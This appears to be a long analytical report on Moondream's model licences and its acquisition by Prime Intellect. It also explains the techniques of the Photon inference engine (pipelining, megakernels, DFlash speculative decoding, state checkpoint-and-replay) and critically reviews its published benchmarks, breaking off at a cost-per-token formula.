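### What the licences allow

Moondream's terms became stricter after its second model, then somewhat simpler. The company's legal name is M87 Labs, and the newer licences use it.

| Product | Licence | Main limit |
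|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2 | Apache 2.0 | Almost none |
| Moondream 3 Preview | Business Source License 1.1, with extra permissions | No paid product that competes with M87 Labs' own |
| Moondream 3.1 | Moondream Model License 1.0 | No general-purpose hosting for others |
| Photon engine | Apache 2.0 | Almost none |
| Photon's megakernels | Free to run | Moondream keeps the compiler that makes them |

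The files in Korrapati's *vikhyatk/moondream2* repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face are under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the notices. A cloud company could therefore host Moondream 2 and charge for it without asking permission.

The license for M87 Labs' next model, *moondream3-preview* (2025), allows research, internal use and most commercial use, but anyone who wants to sell hosted or embedded access to the model now needs a separate deal.

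Moondream (2026) then wrote its own licence for 3.1, which lets a business build the model into a product, even a paid one, but not sell access to the model itself. For example, a business may offer a service that monitors shop shelves, but it needs a separate commercial licence for a service that accepts any picture and any question, or one that lets customers fine-tune the model. The licence also rules out some ways round the ban, such as running a separate copy for each customer or splitting general access into several single-task services.

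Under this rule, a customer may rent a GPU from a neocloud and run Moondream on it, but the neocloud needs a licence to run the same model on the same GPU and sell the customer access. Before October, Prime Intellect would have needed one too. As the owner, it can presumably now host 3.1 freely, while its competitors have to ask it for permission. Cloudflare must already have some such agreement with Moondream, but neither company has published the terms.

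The restriction may matter less than it seems, because few people appear to use the newest model. Hugging Face showed 11,904 downloads in a month on Moondream's page for the 3.1 weights. The company reports more than five million downloads for all its vision models. Unless the two counts measure very different things, nearly all the downloads are of older models, probably mostly Moondream 2, which anyone may host.

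Photon has different terms, which let anyone modify and redistribute the engine. The megakernels are free to run, but Moondream has kept the compiler that produces them private. An outside developer could maintain the engine but could not use the compiler to make a megakernel for a new model or chip. For that, Photon's users depend on Prime Intellect, which now owns the compiler.

### What users can count on after the sale

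The companies have promised little in public. According to the summary of the acquisition notice on Moondream's blog, together they will "accelerate open models and fast multimodal AI". That goal does not commit Prime Intellect to keeping any particular product, price or free service.

The licences give users of the models firmer protection. The grant for Moondream 3.1 is perpetual and free of charge, and each release stays under the version of the licence it came with. A new owner therefore can't withdraw 3.1 from people who follow the licence. Someone who breaks its terms for the first time has 30 days after notice to fix the violation. But Prime Intellect could release the next model on stricter terms, or not release one.

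The hosted service's future is less certain. In the 3.1 card, Moondream promises to support each minor version of the service for at least 12 months after its successor comes out, but it is unclear whether that promise would apply if Prime Intellect closed the service. In May 2026 Moondream's home page also offered every user $5 of free credit a month, but a company can end such an offer at any time.

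Customers who paid for fine-tuning face more risk than those who use the standard model. Anyone can run the standard 3.1 on their own machine without an account, but users need a key from Moondream to run a fine-tuned version, even locally. If the company stopped issuing or accepting keys, those customers might have to find another way to run models they had paid to train.

It is also unclear how much time the founders will have for vision. In an August post, Moondream presented Photon as an engine for "physical AI", meaning robots, cameras and industrial machines, and asked companies in those fields to work with it. In the same post, the company said that vLLM and SGLang, the main open-source engines, already suited agents. Two months later, Allen and Korrapati took charge of inference at Prime Intellect, whose own heaviest known use of inference is for coding agents.

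Moondream published five blog posts in September and promised weekly updates to Photon. On 28 November, the acquisition notice was still its newest post. Six weeks is a long gap for Moondream, but it is weak evidence that work has stopped, because the notes for each Photon version go on a separate page and the team may now be working on software that Prime Intellect uses internally or releases under its own name.

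## How does Photon make a model run faster?

Photon speeds up inference by cutting the time the GPU spends waiting for the CPU, switching between kernels and fetching weights from memory. Since September, it has also been able to produce several tokens in one pass with some models. Nearly all public information about its methods comes from Moondream, whose posts describe them in useful detail. But Photon's central compiler is private, so outsiders can measure its results but cannot inspect it.

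### Overlapping the CPU's work with the GPU's

In the simplest decode loop, the GPU sits idle while the CPU records a token and plans the next step. Moondream calls this gap a bubble in its June post. The GPU begins its part of each step with a forward pass, a single run of the model that scores every token in the vocabulary. In Photon, the GPU also picks the next token from those scores, which is called sampling.

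Suppose the GPU's part of a step takes 2.0 milliseconds and the CPU's part takes 0.7. If they run one after the other, a step lasts 2.7 milliseconds and the loop completes about 370 steps a second. If the CPU works while the GPU runs the next step, a step lasts 2.0 milliseconds and the loop completes 500 steps a second. This 35% gain matches the largest that Moondream measured.

The overlap is possible because the previous token, which the GPU needs before it can start on the next one, is already in the GPU's memory. The next forward pass can read it from there while a copy travels to the CPU in the background. The engine needs that copy only to record the token, send it to the user and check whether the reply is complete. Moondream calls this pipelined decoding, and it needs three precautions to work safely.

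The first is an extra set of buffers, the areas of memory that hold a step's input, scores and chosen token. Photon sets up its buffers once and reuses them, because reserving memory during a run can force the GPU to pause. With only one set, step 8 could overwrite the results of step 7 before the CPU had read them. Photon therefore alternates between two sets, reusing each only after the CPU has finished with it. The GPU still runs one forward pass at a time.

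The second concerns replies that have to follow a fixed format. When a Moondream model detects objects, for example, it repeatedly outputs a horizontal position, a vertical position and a size. Photon enforces this format by setting the score of every disallowed token to minus infinity before sampling, so that its probability is zero. The allowed tokens depend on the previous token, which the CPU may not have processed yet. But only sampling needs to know which tokens are allowed, so Photon can start the forward pass for token 8 immediately while the CPU records token 7 and works out what is allowed next. Photon samples token 8 once both the forward pass and the CPU's work are done. Ordinary text has no such rules, so Photon can also sample it without waiting for the CPU.

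The third deals with requests that have just finished. If token 7 ends a reply, the GPU is already computing token 8 for the same request by the time the CPU detects this, and the engine can't cancel work it has sent to the GPU. Photon lets the step run and ignores the result. Moondream calls such a request a zombie. The user gets the finished reply straight away, but Photon counts the running steps that still include the request and frees the request's part of the KV cache only when the count reaches zero. Otherwise the leftover step could write into memory that Photon had reassigned to another request.

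Prefill goes through the same pipeline, so the GPU can process a new prompt while the CPU records tokens for other users. This matters for vision models, which spend most of their time on prefill because their answers are short.

### What the overlap gains

Moondream predicts the gain with a short formula:

speed-up = (*T*_block / *T*_pipe) × (1 − *z*)

Here *T*_block is the length of a step when the processors take turns, *T*_pipe is its length when their work overlaps, and *z* is the share of work wasted on finished requests. A single request of 115 tokens wastes one pass, so *z* is a little under 1%. In a large batch the waste is almost zero, because the GPU has to read the weights for the other requests anyway.

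The engineers then ran Moondream 2 both ways on two GPUs, NVIDIA's B200 and the RTX 3090, a much older gaming card:

| GPU | Requests at once | Step when taking turns (ms) | Step with overlap (ms) | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 1 | 5.44 | 5.10 | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| RTX 3090 | 8 | 7.52 | 6.97 | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| RTX 3090 | 32 | 11.74 | 10.52 | 11.1% | 11.6% |
| B200 | 1 | 3.11 | 2.63 | 17.2% | 17.6% |
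| B200 | 8 | 4.04 | 3.30 | 22.2% | 21.9% |
| B200 | 32 | 5.55 | 3.98 | 39.1% | 35.4% |

The predictions are close, which suggests that the engineers understood where the time was going. The gain is larger on the faster GPU because the CPU's work doesn't shrink when the GPU speeds up. The gain also grows with the number of requests. On the B200, the overlap hides about half a millisecond per step with one request and 1.6 milliseconds with 32, while the GPU's part of the step grows by only 50%.

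The "up to 35%" figure is the best of six results and comes from a model with about 2 billion weights. Larger models gain less because each forward pass takes longer. If a pass took 10 milliseconds and the overlap hid half a millisecond, the gain would be about 5%.

The comparison is also between two versions of Photon, and other engines overlap this work too. SGLang has such a feature, which Chen, Liang and Liu (2026) turned on for the speed tests in *DFlash*, their paper on a drafting method that Photon later adopted. The overlap is easy to lose by accident. At one point Photon's pipelined version ran no faster than the old one because a single copy was making the CPU wait. Fixing that copy raised the speed by 34% on the B200.

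### One program instead of hundreds

Pipelining closes the gap between one step and the next, but each step also has small gaps within it. A conventional engine runs the model as a long series of kernels. Normally the GPU finishes one kernel before it starts the next, so the parts of the chip that finish early wait for the rest. Each kernel also writes its results to the GPU's main memory, and the next one reads them back.

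An engine can reduce the CPU's share of this overhead by recording the whole series of launches once and replaying it with a single command. Photon was already doing this in June, but the boundaries between kernels remain. If a pass uses 400 kernels and the GPU loses 2 microseconds at each boundary, the total loss is 0.8 milliseconds. That is only 4% of a 20-millisecond pass, but almost a quarter of a 3.4-millisecond one. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026), a post from the organisation behind SGLang, points out that an engine with only one request has no batch over which to spread this overhead.

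A megakernel replaces the series with one large program. In Photon 2.0, according to Moondream's *Changes by release* (2026), the CPU still handles requests, turns text into tokens and decodes image files, while the model itself runs inside a single GPU program. Because that program contains the whole computation, it can start fetching the weights for one operation while the GPU is still calculating the previous one. It can also combine neighbouring operations, such as rescaling a set of numbers and rounding them to 8 bits, without writing them to memory in between.

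For a single token, those intermediate numbers take up very little space, so skipping the trip saves waiting time more than bandwidth. This is increasingly worthwhile. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* note that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs, while the delay before the first data arrives hasn't improved at all. (The same articles describe another engine, TileRT, that also compiles decoding into one program.)

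In its August launch post, Moondream wrote that optimising across these boundaries mattered more than the time saved on launches. That is plausible, but the company hasn't shown it with numbers. It tested pipelining by turning it on and off, but its posts on Photon 2.0 and 2.6 include no such test for the megakernel. They compare Photon as a whole with other engines, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed comes from the megakernel.

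### Why Moondream wrote a compiler

The first version of Photon, which had no compiler, used custom kernels that Moondream's engineers wrote by hand and tuned for each type of hardware, according to the company's *photon real time vision ai is finally here*. Because the same people made Photon and the model, they could also design the model with particular chips in mind.

This became a lot of work as the number of chips grew. For version 1.2.0, released in June 2026, Moondream wrote kernels for Apple's chips that covered attention, the KV cache, the routing of tokens to experts, sampling and more. For NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, it wrote new kernels for the experts and for attention in prefill and decode. All of these kernels were for two models, Moondream 2 and Moondream 3.

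The launch post for Photon 2.0 describes the problem as "Every model × every chip × every deployment objective". Objectives vary: one customer wants the most output from a GPU, another wants the quickest answer, and a third has to fit several models into a robot's memory. Ten models, seven chips and three objectives would make 210 combinations. Moondream couldn't rely on hundreds of outside contributors for this kind of tuning, as vendors of large engines can.

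A compiler generates the GPU program from a description of the model, so an improvement to the compiler can benefit every model it supports. For example, Moondream added 8-bit weights for Qwen3.5-27B in the compiler, so it shouldn't have to repeat the work for the next model that uses 8-bit weights.

The pace of releases supports the argument. On 3 August, Photon 2.0 ran Moondream's models and small versions of Qwen and Gemma on one type of GPU, the H100. By 9 September, the release notes listed seven GPU types from four NVIDIA generations. But Moondream had not yet published speed figures for vision and language models in that version, so it had not shown that Photon was fast on all seven.

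With Photon 2.0, Moondream also stopped supporting new installations on two kinds of hardware that the old version could use: the A10 GPU and the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. The A10 was back on the list of supported hardware in September, but the Jetson wasn't, which was awkward because Moondream was advertising the engine to robot makers.

The compiler decides how to divide up a multiplication. A GPU has many small processors, and the program cuts each large block of weights into tiles that these processors can handle separately. For example, suppose a block produces 4,096 outputs on a GPU with 150 processors. If each tile covers 128 outputs, there are only 32 tiles, and most of the GPU sits idle. Reducing the tile size to 32 outputs creates 128 tiles, enough to keep most of the processors in use.

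Smaller tiles give the processors more pieces of work to coordinate, so they aren't always better. Tiles also divide up the tokens in a batch. If a tile covers 16 tokens and the batch has 128, the GPU may have to fetch the same weights eight times. With a tile covering all 128 tokens, it would fetch them once, but the tile would be mostly empty when a batch had only 16 tokens. Larger tiles also take up more of each processor's registers, its small and very fast working memory.

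Photon's compiler uses a cost model to weigh these effects and pick a plan, according to Moondream's post on Photon 2.6, which Releasebot reproduces. The best plan depends on the workload as well as the model and the chip, which is another reason to generate the program automatically. An engineer who tuned the tiles for a busy server would have to start again for a customer who sends one request at a time.

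### The memory limit and 8-bit weights

Even a perfect compiler can't make a pass through the model faster than the GPU can read the weights. NVIDIA lists 64 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for its DGX B200, which has eight B200 GPUs, so each GPU can read 8 terabytes a second. With one-byte weights, a pass through Qwen3.5-27B therefore takes at least 3.4 milliseconds, for a maximum of 296 passes a second. With two-byte weights, the usual size, it takes at least 6.75 milliseconds, for a maximum of 148.

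Real engines fall short of these limits because they also have to read the KV cache, do the arithmetic and process the prompt. Z Lab's *Qwen3.5 27B DFlash*, a model page from the group behind DFlash, reports 84 tokens a second for a single request on one B200 with ordinary decoding in SGLang. The test apparently used the two-byte weights, in which case the engine reached 57% of the limit.

Storing each weight in one byte doubles the limit. Photon 2.6 uses the FP8 format, which has only 256 possible bit patterns, too few to represent weights of very different sizes accurately. The model file therefore groups the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block. The GPU multiplies each 8-bit number by its block's scale to get a value close to the original weight. Photon also rounds the numbers passing through the model to 8 bits so it can use the GPU's fast 8-bit arithmetic units.

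Rounding loses some information, so an 8-bit model may occasionally give a different answer from the original. Moondream used an FP8 version of the model from Qwen's own collection, which other engines can also run, so the advantage of rounding isn't specific to Photon.

Photon generates 411 tokens a second for a single request, so it must average at least 1.4 tokens per pass if it runs at most 296 passes a second. The megakernel can't raise that limit on passes, because it still has to read every weight on each one.

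### Guessing several tokens with DFlash

The extra tokens come from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses tokens and the large model, called the target, checks them. The target can check the guesses in parallel because they are already there, just as the prompt is during prefill. With one user, checking 16 tokens takes only a little longer than computing one, since the GPU reads the weights once either way.

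Photon uses a draft method called DFlash, which works in blocks of 16 positions. According to *DScale* (2026), the first position holds a token the target model has already chosen, and the draft model predicts the other 15. The target model then computes its own token for each position. The engine keeps the predictions before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one with the target model's token, and starts the next block from there.

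Suppose the coding agent has just written "return", and the draft model continues with "total / count". The target model would also output "total" and "/", but its next token would be "max", the start of an expression that prevents division by zero. The engine keeps the two correct guesses, adds "max", and discards "count" and any guesses after it, even correct ones. One pass of the target therefore produces three tokens, and it would still produce one if the first guess were wrong.

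This way, the draft model can't lower the quality of the answer. If the engine always takes the target's most likely token, as in Moondream's test, it accepts a guess only if it matches that token. The resulting text is the same as with ordinary decoding, as *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains, except in rare cases where rounding differences decide between two almost equally likely tokens.

Many services instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which requires a different rule. If the target gives a guessed token probability *p* and the draft model gave it *q*, the engine accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens the draft model gave less probability than the target did. This rule preserves the target's probabilities exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the target gives them 60% and 40% while the draft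 model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes the first token 80% of the time, and the engine accepts three quarters of those proposals, so it outputs that token 60% of the time. It outputs the second token 40% of the time, because it accepts that token whenever the draft model proposes it (20%) and uses it whenever it rejects the first (another 20%).

### How the draft model works so fast

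Drafting takes time too, and Chen and colleagues express the trade-off as

time per token = (*T*_draft + *T*_verify) / *τ*

where *τ* is the average number of tokens that each round of drafting and checking produces. Most earlier draft models wrote their guesses one at a time, so 15 guesses took 15 passes. To keep *T*_draft low, engineers had to make those models tiny, which made their guesses worse.

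DFlash's draft model is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in missing parts of a text. It fills all 15 empty positions in a single pass, so it can have more layers, usually five, and still be quick. Diffusion models generally write worse text than ordinary language models, but this matters less here because the target checks every token.

The numbers a large model computes as it processes text already contain some information about tokens further ahead. DFlash also takes these numbers from five of the target's layers and feeds them into every layer of the draft model. When Chen and colleagues trained a draft model without this input, it typically made decoding only two to three times as fast.

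They also gave more weight in training to the early positions in each block, because an early mistake spoils the rest of the block. For blocks of 16, the weight at position *k* is exp(−(*k* − 1)/7), so the first guess counts about seven times as much as the fifteenth.

A log in *Qwen3.5 27B optimisation thread starting at 30+ t/s TP=1*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows how quickly the guesses get worse. A user ran DFlash with a 4-bit version of the model and recorded how often the engine accepted the guess at each position. The rate was 82% for the first guess, 42% for the third and about 1% for the tenth. The average number of tokens per round is one plus the sum of the rates for all positions, or 4.15. The engine discarded about four fifths of the guesses, but generating them took little enough computation for the method to be worthwhile.

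Chen and colleagues got better results with Qwen3.5-27B on a B200. With eight requests at once, each round produced 5.5 tokens on a chat test, 7.7 on mathematics and 9.1 on code. Total output was 2.5 to 3.9 times as high as without drafting. Code probably does best because much of it follows fixed patterns.

Z Lab reports 397 tokens a second for a single request on the same mathematics test with DFlash. At 7.7 tokens per round, that works out to about 19 milliseconds a round, compared with 12 for an ordinary step at 84 tokens a second. A round therefore takes about 60% longer than a step but produces nearly eight times as many tokens.

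Moondream's post does not give the number of tokens per round. If Photon generated 5.5 to 9.1, its 411 tokens a second would mean rounds of 13 to 22 milliseconds, at least four times the minimum needed to read the weights. Even at three tokens per round, a round would take about 7 milliseconds. Drafting and prompt processing, which Moondream included in its measurement, account for part of the gap. But the post's claim that megakernels let Photon serve a model "as fast as the hardware allows" looks exaggerated for Qwen3.5-27B.

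### Where drafting helps less

Drafting gives the largest speedup when there is only one user. With 32 users, the target checks 512 positions in each pass, and the arithmetic can take longer than reading the weights. Much of that arithmetic goes into guesses that the engine discards. When Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM on the chat test, DFlash tripled the speed for one request but raised total output by only 30% with 32 requests at once. They suggest using smaller blocks on a busy server.

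Long prompts are a problem too, because the standard draft models learned from short texts. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B summarise government reports, its draft model produced 4.5 tokens per round with prompts of 1,000 tokens and 2.1 with prompts of 32,000. Further training on 1,600 long examples raised the second figure to 3.6. Moondream's test used three short prompts and the standard draft model, so the gain would probably be smaller for a coding agent with 146,000 tokens of history.

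Checking the guesses takes much longer than making them. *DScale* reports that checking took 83% of the GPU's working time and drafting took 11% when DFlash ran Qwen3-8B on an older A100 GPU with 16 requests at once. Moondream also concentrated on the check. When Photon serves a single request, the target's pass runs as a megakernel, and the engine handles drafting and acceptance around it, so "one GPU program" accurately describes the target's pass but not the whole round. The post makes the single-program claim only for one request at a time, and doesn't specify whether it also holds for two, four or eight.

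The compiler also needed a new way to represent the work. The 16 positions in a draft block belong to one text, and each depends on those before it, whereas 16 tokens from different users are independent and the GPU can process them in any order. This dependence is particularly hard to handle in Qwen3.5 because most of its layers are not ordinary attention layers.

### Undoing a wrong guess

The target model processes a guessed token before rejecting it, so the engine has to remove that token's effects. This is easy in an attention layer because the KV cache is a list with a separate entry for each token. If the engine accepts the first three tokens of a block, it shortens the list to end after the third, and later tokens can't attend to the rest. The rejected entries can stay in memory until new ones overwrite them.

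Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and according to the model card from Qwen, only one in four uses attention. The other 48 are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Instead of keeping an entry for each token, such a layer keeps one table of numbers of a fixed size, its recurrent state, and changes the whole table with every token. The advantage is that the state doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, write the update as

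*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ (*I* − *β*ₜ *k*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ) + *β*ₜ *v*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ

The layer first scales down everything in the old state by a factor *α*. The part in brackets, where *I* is the identity matrix, weakens whatever the state held under the token's key *k*. The last term then writes the token's value *v* under that key, with strength *β*.

A simplified state made of a single number shows the difficulty. Suppose the state is 10, and each token multiplies it by 0.9 and adds an input. Three guessed tokens with inputs 2, 4 and 1 change it to 11, then 13.9, then 13.51. If the target accepts only the first guess, the engine needs to go back to 11. But the state holds only 13.51, which combines all three inputs, so the engine can't remove the rejected tokens by shortening a list.

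One solution is to save a copy of the state after every guess. vLLM does this, according to Liou and colleagues, but the copies take up a lot of memory. In Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA model with a similar kind of layer, each layer's state takes 4 mebibytes per request. If Qwen's were the same size, its 48 recurrent layers would need 192 mebibytes for one request. Saving a copy for each of 16 positions would take about 3 gibibytes, which a B200 could write in 0.4 milliseconds. With eight requests, the copies would take 26 gigabytes and over 3 milliseconds to write, about as long as reading all the model's weights.

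Photon instead keeps the state from before the block, called a checkpoint, along with the inputs from each guessed token. In the example with one number, it would keep 10 and the inputs 2, 4 and 1. When the target accepts only the first guess, Photon goes back to 10 and applies just the first input: 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11. Moondream calls this checkpoint-and-replay. If the target accepts the whole block, Photon skips the replay and uses the state the check already produced.

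The replay takes little work because Photon has already saved each token's key, value and other inputs. Calculating them requires the GPU to read large blocks of weights, but the replay only repeats the small update to the state. During the check, the compiled program keeps the changing state in the processors' registers, so it doesn't have to access main memory after every guess. Each request has its own checkpoint, so one user can gain nine tokens in a round while another gains two.

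Moondream credits ReplaySSM as the inspiration. The method was already public when Photon 2.6 came out in September, and the paper by Liou and colleagues followed in October. Tri Dao, one of the paper's authors, invested in Prime Intellect in 2025.

Photon's version rebuilds the state after each rejection, whereas ReplaySSM keeps an old checkpoint for several rounds, along with a list of the inputs since then, and calculates the model's output directly from the two. To undo a guess, it only has to shorten the list, much as with a KV cache. It writes a new checkpoint when the list is full, which happened after about 16 accepted tokens in the paper's tests.

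The difference matters little with one user, because reading a checkpoint and writing the updated one takes about 0.05 milliseconds at the state size above. With 256 requests at once, these reads and writes would take about 13 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as reading the weights. Liou and colleagues found that earlier methods that re-ran the updates after a rejection were at best a few per cent faster than vLLM's copies on a busy server. On two models with about 120 billion weights, ReplaySSM reached about 1.8 times the output of vLLM's speculative decoding with 256 requests. Photon's published results for Qwen3.5-27B only go up to eight requests at once, and its simpler method is probably good enough at that load.

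## How much faster is Photon in published tests?

In Moondream's tests, Photon ranges from no faster than other engines to almost five times as fast, depending mainly on the model and on which engine Moondream compared it with. On Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested, Photon is 11 to 23% faster. Moondream compared total output only up to eight simultaneous requests, so the results don't cover the busy servers that most cloud companies run.

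### Small vision-language models

For the launch of Photon 2.0 on 3 August, Moondream ran seven models on one H100 GPU: Moondream 3, two small versions of Google's Gemma 4, and four sizes of Qwen3.5 with up to 9 billion weights. Each engine received the same 512 requests from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. Moondream kept one, two, four or eight requests in progress, starting a new request whenever one finished, and measured how many were completed per second.

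According to Moondream's release notes, Photon was faster than vLLM and SGLang in all 52 comparisons, running 1.01 to 2.33 times as fast. The tests covered seven models at four levels of concurrency, giving 28 comparisons with vLLM and 24 with SGLang, which can't run Moondream 3. A 1% lead is effectively a tie, since two runs of the same engine can easily differ by that much. The models answered questions about charts, which usually have short answers, so the test mostly measures how quickly an engine processes an image and a prompt. That makes it relevant to customers who process camera images, but a poor guide to speed for coding agents, which write much longer replies.

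Moondream's *Performance* (2026), a page of results dated 30 August, also reports 52 wins on the H100, but with a largest lead of three times. A newer version of Photon may explain the increase. On the faster B200, Moondream's *Photon 2.1* reports 51 wins out of 52, by up to 2.8 times, but does not name the exception.

The performance page also lists 85.5 gigabytes of GPU memory for every model, including one with only 0.8 billion weights. That is nearly all of an H100's memory. Either Photon reserves nearly all the memory by default, or Moondream listed the card's capacity instead of what the engine used. The difference matters to robot makers because Moondream advertises Photon for machines where several models share a GPU.

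An earlier result is harder to interpret because it mixes the effects of the model, the engine and the settings. In July, Moondream reported that Moondream 3.1 handled 34 requests a second, seven times as many as the next fastest model it tested. Only Moondream's model ran on Photon, while the others ran on vLLM or Hugging Face's general-purpose Transformers library. Moondream also set every model to its highest reasoning level, which slows down models that reason at length.

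### Qwen3.5-27B

The test of 29 September is more relevant to Prime Intellect because it uses a larger, general-purpose language model. Moondream ran Qwen3.5-27B on one B200 in Photon 2.6 and vLLM 0.30.0, and published these totals in a post that Releasebot reproduces:

| Requests at once | Photon (tokens per second) | vLLM (tokens per second) | Photon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | 346 | 1.19 times |
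| 2 | 825 | 671 | 1.23 times |
| 4 | 1,259 | 1,089 | 1.16 times |
| 8 | 2,206 | 1,989 | 1.11 times |

Both engines used the same prompts, 8-bit weights and DFlash draft model, and both always picked the most likely token. They should therefore have accepted nearly the same guesses from the draft model, so the difference in speed probably comes from the engines themselves.

Photon's lead is 1.19 times with one request, rises slightly with two, and falls to 1.11 times with eight. This would be expected if Photon mainly saves a fixed amount of waiting in each pass, because that saving matters less as the passes get longer. On its home page, Moondream describes Photon as an engine for small batches, and vLLM and SGLang as engines for large queues. It has not published results for this model with 16, 32 or more requests, where the lead might shrink further or disappear.

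The test was also very small. Moondream ran its three short prompts three times each after a warm-up. With one request at a time and replies limited to 256 tokens, these runs produced at most 2,304 tokens, or less than six seconds of work for Photon. Moondream also turned on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, so many replies probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. Since the model always picked the most likely token, repeating a prompt should have produced almost the same text. The repetitions can show that the timing was stable, but not how the engines would perform on other prompts.

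An engine that uses drafting can run at very different speeds on different prompts. BestHub's *Qwen3.5-27B-DFlash Delivers Up to 5× Faster Inference Without Quality Loss* summarises results for the same model and draft method with one request at a time. The speed was 427 tokens a second on HumanEval, a programming test, and 255 on MT-Bench, a chat test. That gap is much larger than the one between Photon and vLLM.

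It is also hard to predict which prompts will speed up the most. NVIDIA lists a larger speedup from DFlash on mathematics (5.1 times) than on programming (4.2 times) with the smaller Qwen3-8B, whereas BestHub's figures for the 27B model show the opposite. In a post on AMD's GPUs, vLLM (2026) likewise found that the gain from drafting depended on the model, the draft model and the workload.

Moondream called its result the fastest inference it knew of for Qwen3.5-27B. The 427 tokens a second on HumanEval is faster than that. With eight requests at once, Z Lab measured 2,270 tokens a second on mathematics problems in SGLang, slightly more than Photon's 2,206. These results don't show that SGLang is faster, because the prompts differed and Z Lab allowed replies of up to 4,096 tokens. But they make SGLang an obvious rival to include. Moondream included it in August but left it out of this test.

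Moondream scored the engines' accuracy in the ChartQA test, but its post on Qwen3.5-27B reports no accuracy check. Speed tests alone can miss serious bugs. In an account of its own work on Qwen3.5, vLLM (2026) describes timing errors in KV cache transfers that cut accuracy to zero when a speed feature was on. Nothing suggests that Photon has a similar bug, but a short accuracy test would have helped rule one out.

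### Speech recognition and generation

Photon's largest leads are in speech recognition. Moondream first tested four models on the H100 and B200, with one and eight requests at once, and Photon won all 16 comparisons. The smallest lead was 1.2 times, and the largest was 3.1 times, for OpenAI's Whisper against vLLM on a B200. In September it tested three of the models on three older or smaller GPUs, the L4, A10 and A100, with one to eight requests:

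| Model | Rival engine | Photon's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, 0.6 billion weights | NVIDIA's NeMo | 3.1 to 4.8 times |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 billion weights | Qwen's own software on vLLM | 1.1 to 2.2 times |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion weights | Qwen's own software on vLLM | 1.0 to 1.2 times |

Photon won 35 of these 36 comparisons and tied one. The two 0.6-billion-weight models are the same size, so much of the difference in Photon's lead between them may come from the rival engine. NeMo is a toolkit for building and training speech models as well as running them, so it is probably easier to beat than vLLM. Photon's lead almost disappears for the larger Qwen model. Moondream says this is because small GPUs are sometimes already working at full capacity, which leaves little waiting time for Photon to remove.

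Moondream's most realistic test measured speech generation. Requests for Qwen3-TTS arrived at random, averaging six a second, for five minutes after a warm-up. The total was about 1,800 requests, far more than in the Qwen3.5-27B test. In all four comparisons, Moondream measured how long the engine took to produce the first audible sound. Photon took less than 85 milliseconds for 95% of requests. This was 56 to 70% less than the time vLLM-Omni, a version of vLLM for speech and other media, needed for the same share. Moondream also adjusted vLLM-Omni's settings to suit the task. The test doesn't show how many requests either engine could handle in total.

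The records for the speech recognition tests are incomplete. For each vision-language model, the performance page gives a long code that identifies the exact version of the weights. For all four speech models, the code is "deadbeef" repeated five times, which programmers use as a placeholder. The results may still be correct, but anyone who wants to repeat the tests has to guess which versions Moondream used. The dates don't match either. The performance page dates the H100 tests 30 August, while Moondream's *Qwen 3* gives 3 August as the date the company last verified those models on that GPU.

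### Starting a model

A cold start is the time from launching the engine to its first complete answer. It matters when a service adds GPUs during a busy period or restarts after a crash. It could also matter for custom models like Ramp's, which the host could shut down at night if they restarted quickly in the morning.

In the August launch post, Moondream wrote that Photon started faster than vLLM and SGLang on every model they supported. Its results from 30 August don't support this for Gemma:

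| Model | Photon (seconds) | vLLM (seconds) | SGLang (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 175 | 379 | 122 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 197 | 383 | 127 |
| Moondream 3 | 20.0 | 170 | not supported |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 18.0 | 300 | 138 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 20.6 | 284 | 138 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 43.6 | 308 | 133 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.9 | 300 | 135 |

SGLang started both Gemma models about a minute sooner than Photon did. Size can't be the reason, because Photon started the larger Qwen3.5 9B in less than a third of the time it needed for either Gemma model. Moondream hasn't explained the difference.

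The claim may have been true when Moondream made it. At launch, Moondream reported that Photon cut start time by up to 66% compared with vLLM and 55% compared with SGLang. In the later table, the largest reductions are 94% and 87%, so either Photon or the test changed a lot in four weeks. Moondream measured each start only once, so small differences are weak evidence, but the gaps for the Qwen models are probably too large to be due to chance.

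### Tests by other people

Moondream ran all the comparisons above. The only known outside test appears in Moondream's announcement of Parakeet Redux, its compressed speech model. A user ran Redux on an AMD desktop processor and compared it with another engine, parakeet.cpp, running an 8-bit version of Parakeet on a powerful NVIDIA workstation GPU. The processor was faster on short clips and nearly as fast as the GPU on longer ones. The result is impressive, but it tests the compressed model as much as Photon, and Moondream had an obvious reason to pick a favourable example.

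Photon is free, and the post on Qwen3.5-27B includes the code to run the model with the same draft model, so anyone who can rent a B200 for a few dollars an hour could test it with their own prompts. The lack of outside tests therefore doesn't mean that Moondream is hiding anything.

A useful outside test would enable prefix caching, which reuses the KV cache from an earlier prompt. Moondream's documentation lists it as a feature of Photon, but the company disabled it for both the ChartQA and Qwen3.5-27B tests. This was reasonable when it repeated the same three prompts, because caching could have let the engines skip most of the work of reading them. But coding agents depend on caching. In *AgentX*, a benchmark of agents' coding sessions, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that the cache covers more than 95% of the prompt. Without it, an engine would have to process at least 20 times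 as many prompt tokens. An engine that manages its cache badly could therefore lose far more time than Photon gains in Moondream's tests.

### The cost of a million tokens

The speed of a rented GPU determines the cost of its output:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

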